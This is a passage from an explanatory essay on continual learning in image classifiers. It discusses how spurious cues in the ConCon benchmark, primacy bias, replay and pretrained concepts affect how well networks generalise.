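Their explanation for small memories is that a network that solved the first task using blue as the cue keeps only the information it needed for that decision. When metal becomes the cue, the network still has the old rule perfectly stored, but that rule now appears wrong, and the network lacks the information needed to learn the right one. This explanation can't apply when all the images are still available.

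The training curves suggest a different explanation. With all past images kept, the network finished by classifying 99.7 per cent of its training images correctly, but only 86 to 91 per cent of new images from the same three tasks. Any rule that fitted the tasks perfectly would have scored at least about 81 per cent on the neutral images. The network scored 72.6 per cent, so it hadn't found such a rule and had evidently memorised many of the training images. Perhaps memorising the exceptions to the cues it already detected was easier than starting to learn about spheres and cubes, but the experiment doesn't show this.

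Networks can lose accuracy in this way even without misleading cues. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) split ordinary data sets into two random halves and trained networks on one half, then on all the data. These networks did worse on new images than networks trained on all the data from the start, and the gap was larger when the first portion was smaller. Logistic regression, which learns no features, was hardly affected. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) found that networks trained in these two stages reach nearly perfect training accuracy, as the network on ConCon did. Networks first trained on data with some wrong labels also generalised worse, even after further training on correct labels.

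Some of the 23 points may therefore not be caused by the changing cues. Busch and colleagues could separate the two effects by splitting the 18,000 strict images at random into three parts and training on those in sequence. Each part would contain the evidence against all three cues, and any remaining gap would come from the staged training alone.

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, offer an account of how early training binds later learning. They call the effect primacy bias. A network can change its features only if its updates are large enough relative to its weights. For networks whose output stays the same when all the weights grow by a common factor, the effective learning rate under gradient descent is

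$$\tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|^2},$$

where $\eta$ is the nominal rate and $\|\theta\|$ the size of the weights. If the weights double in size during the first task, later updates count for a quarter as much. (With Adam, the optimiser used on ConCon, they count for half.) Learning rates also usually fall on a schedule. By the time the complete data arrive, the network can still fit them, but mostly with the features it already has.

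The remedy is to hold the size of the weights constant and raise the learning rate again when the data change. Lyle and colleagues trained networks this way on 10 or 50 per cent of CIFAR-10 and then on all of it, and they ended up as accurate as networks trained on the full dataset from the start. Raising the rate without controlling the size of the weights changed the features less and worked less well. The rate then has to come down again, or the network can't settle on a precise solution.

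Nobody seems to have tried this treatment on ConCon, where it would be a good test of the explanation. If the early features are merely hard to overwrite, the treatment should close most of the gap between 72.6 and 95.7 per cent. It would be riskier for a network that can store only a few old images, because it also makes useful old features easier to overwrite.

There is also some theory on why complete replay may fall short. Ding, Xu and Ji (2026), in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, analyse a small network that keeps all its past data. Each task $p$ has one useful feature of strength $\alpha_p$, hidden in random noise, and $A_{p,k}$ measures how closely that feature is aligned with the feature of task $k$. Whether the network can learn task $k$ depends on the sum

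$$\sum_{p=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{p-1}{k}\right)\alpha_p^3\,A_{p,k}$$

relative to the noise. With three tasks, the factors in brackets are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, so earlier tasks count for more. Strength enters as a cube, which means that a feature twice as strong contributes eight times as much.

If this sum is too small, the network memorises the noise in its training examples and does no better than chance on new ones. Ding and colleagues prove that this can happen to a task the network had already learned, even if it keeps training on all of that task's data. Training on later tasks can also help the network learn an earlier one that it failed to learn at first. Ding and colleagues suggest putting the tasks with the strongest features first. Their model contains no misleading cue, so it doesn't describe ConCon directly. On ConCon, the strongest feature of the first task is the wrong one, so the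 same advice could do harm.

Early training can help as well. In Gu and Shi's experiment with the magenta square, networks that had first learned other categories did better on the new categories without a square than a network trained from scratch. Accuracy on these was 79.6 per cent with the extended Dark Experience Replay, against 70.6 for the network trained from scratch. The first phase of training had no planted cue, which may be why the features learned in it were worth keeping.

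### A model with ready-made concepts

Busch and colleagues repeated the tests with a neuro-symbolic model. They pretrained its first part on similar scenes to turn an image into a list of objects with their shapes, sizes, materials and colours. They trained only the second part, which turns this list into an answer, on ConCon. The model could therefore express the true rule.

In the disjoint version, the model still scored about 51 per cent on the neutral images with every training method. It had the right concepts on its list but didn't use them, because "blue" was also on the list and made the answer easier to predict.

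In the strict version, the model scored 70.8 per cent after joint training and 69.9 per cent after training in sequence on all past images, so the gap shrank from 23 points to about one. This fits the account of primacy bias, since the first tasks couldn't shape features that were fixed in advance. But the model also had less accuracy to lose, because it scored only 80.3 per cent even when trained on neutral images, well below the ResNet-18.

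The fixed concepts were more clearly useful with a small memory. With replay of 100 images, the neuro-symbolic model reached 61.2 per cent and the ResNet-18 reached 51.0. It is presumably easier to learn that blue no longer predicts the class when each stored image is represented as a short list of attributes.

This result also limits what one can conclude from Lesort's success with pretraining. Features learned on CIFAR-100 did not respond to the coloured squares because the squares were meaningless. Blue, metal and large are real attributes of objects, and a good set of features will include them. The red of a cardinal is also a real attribute, so pretraining is unlikely to remove that cue.

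### Synthetic cues and real ones

Busch and colleagues chose artificial images because natural ones may contain several spurious cues at once, and a network that stops using one can switch to another that nobody has noticed. In ConCon, the researchers know every cue and can state exactly which rules fit the data. However, the cues are very simple. Each is a property of a single object, and none depends on position or on relations between objects.

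A greater difference from real data is that the cues are perfect. In each task, all the positive images contain the cue and none of the negative ones do. Lesort expects this to be rare in practice, and on SpuriousCIFAR2 the ordinary methods already performed better when a quarter of the images lacked a square. Exceptions also mattered when Alesiani and colleagues used an existing method to split a single data set into artificial environments and then applied IRM to them. With 50,000 digits, one in ten of which contradicted the colour rule, accuracy rose from 9.7 to 67.2 per cent. With 1,000 digits, it was only 12.7 per cent. A version of ConCon with a few exceptions in each task would show whether the gap between joint and sequential training persists under more realistic conditions.

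Later work has moved towards natural cues. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) tests its method, C³L, on one data set where skin tone is the spurious cue and on another with injected noise. C³L keeps the network's attention on meaningful parts of the image, and it was more accurate on both than BGS and another debiasing method. On bird photographs, the regions it relied on also matched the annotated body parts better than those used by the other methods. However, accuracy measures reliance on a cue only indirectly, because a network can become more accurate for other reasons.

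The closest natural case to a perfect cue is a partial one, such as the cardinal's red. But ConCon is easier than class-incremental learning in one respect, because its two classes return in every task with thousands of new images that contradict the old cue. In class-incremental learning, as Lesort notes, a class normally appears in only one task. When the tanagers arrive, the network gets no new photographs of cardinals to learn how the two differ.
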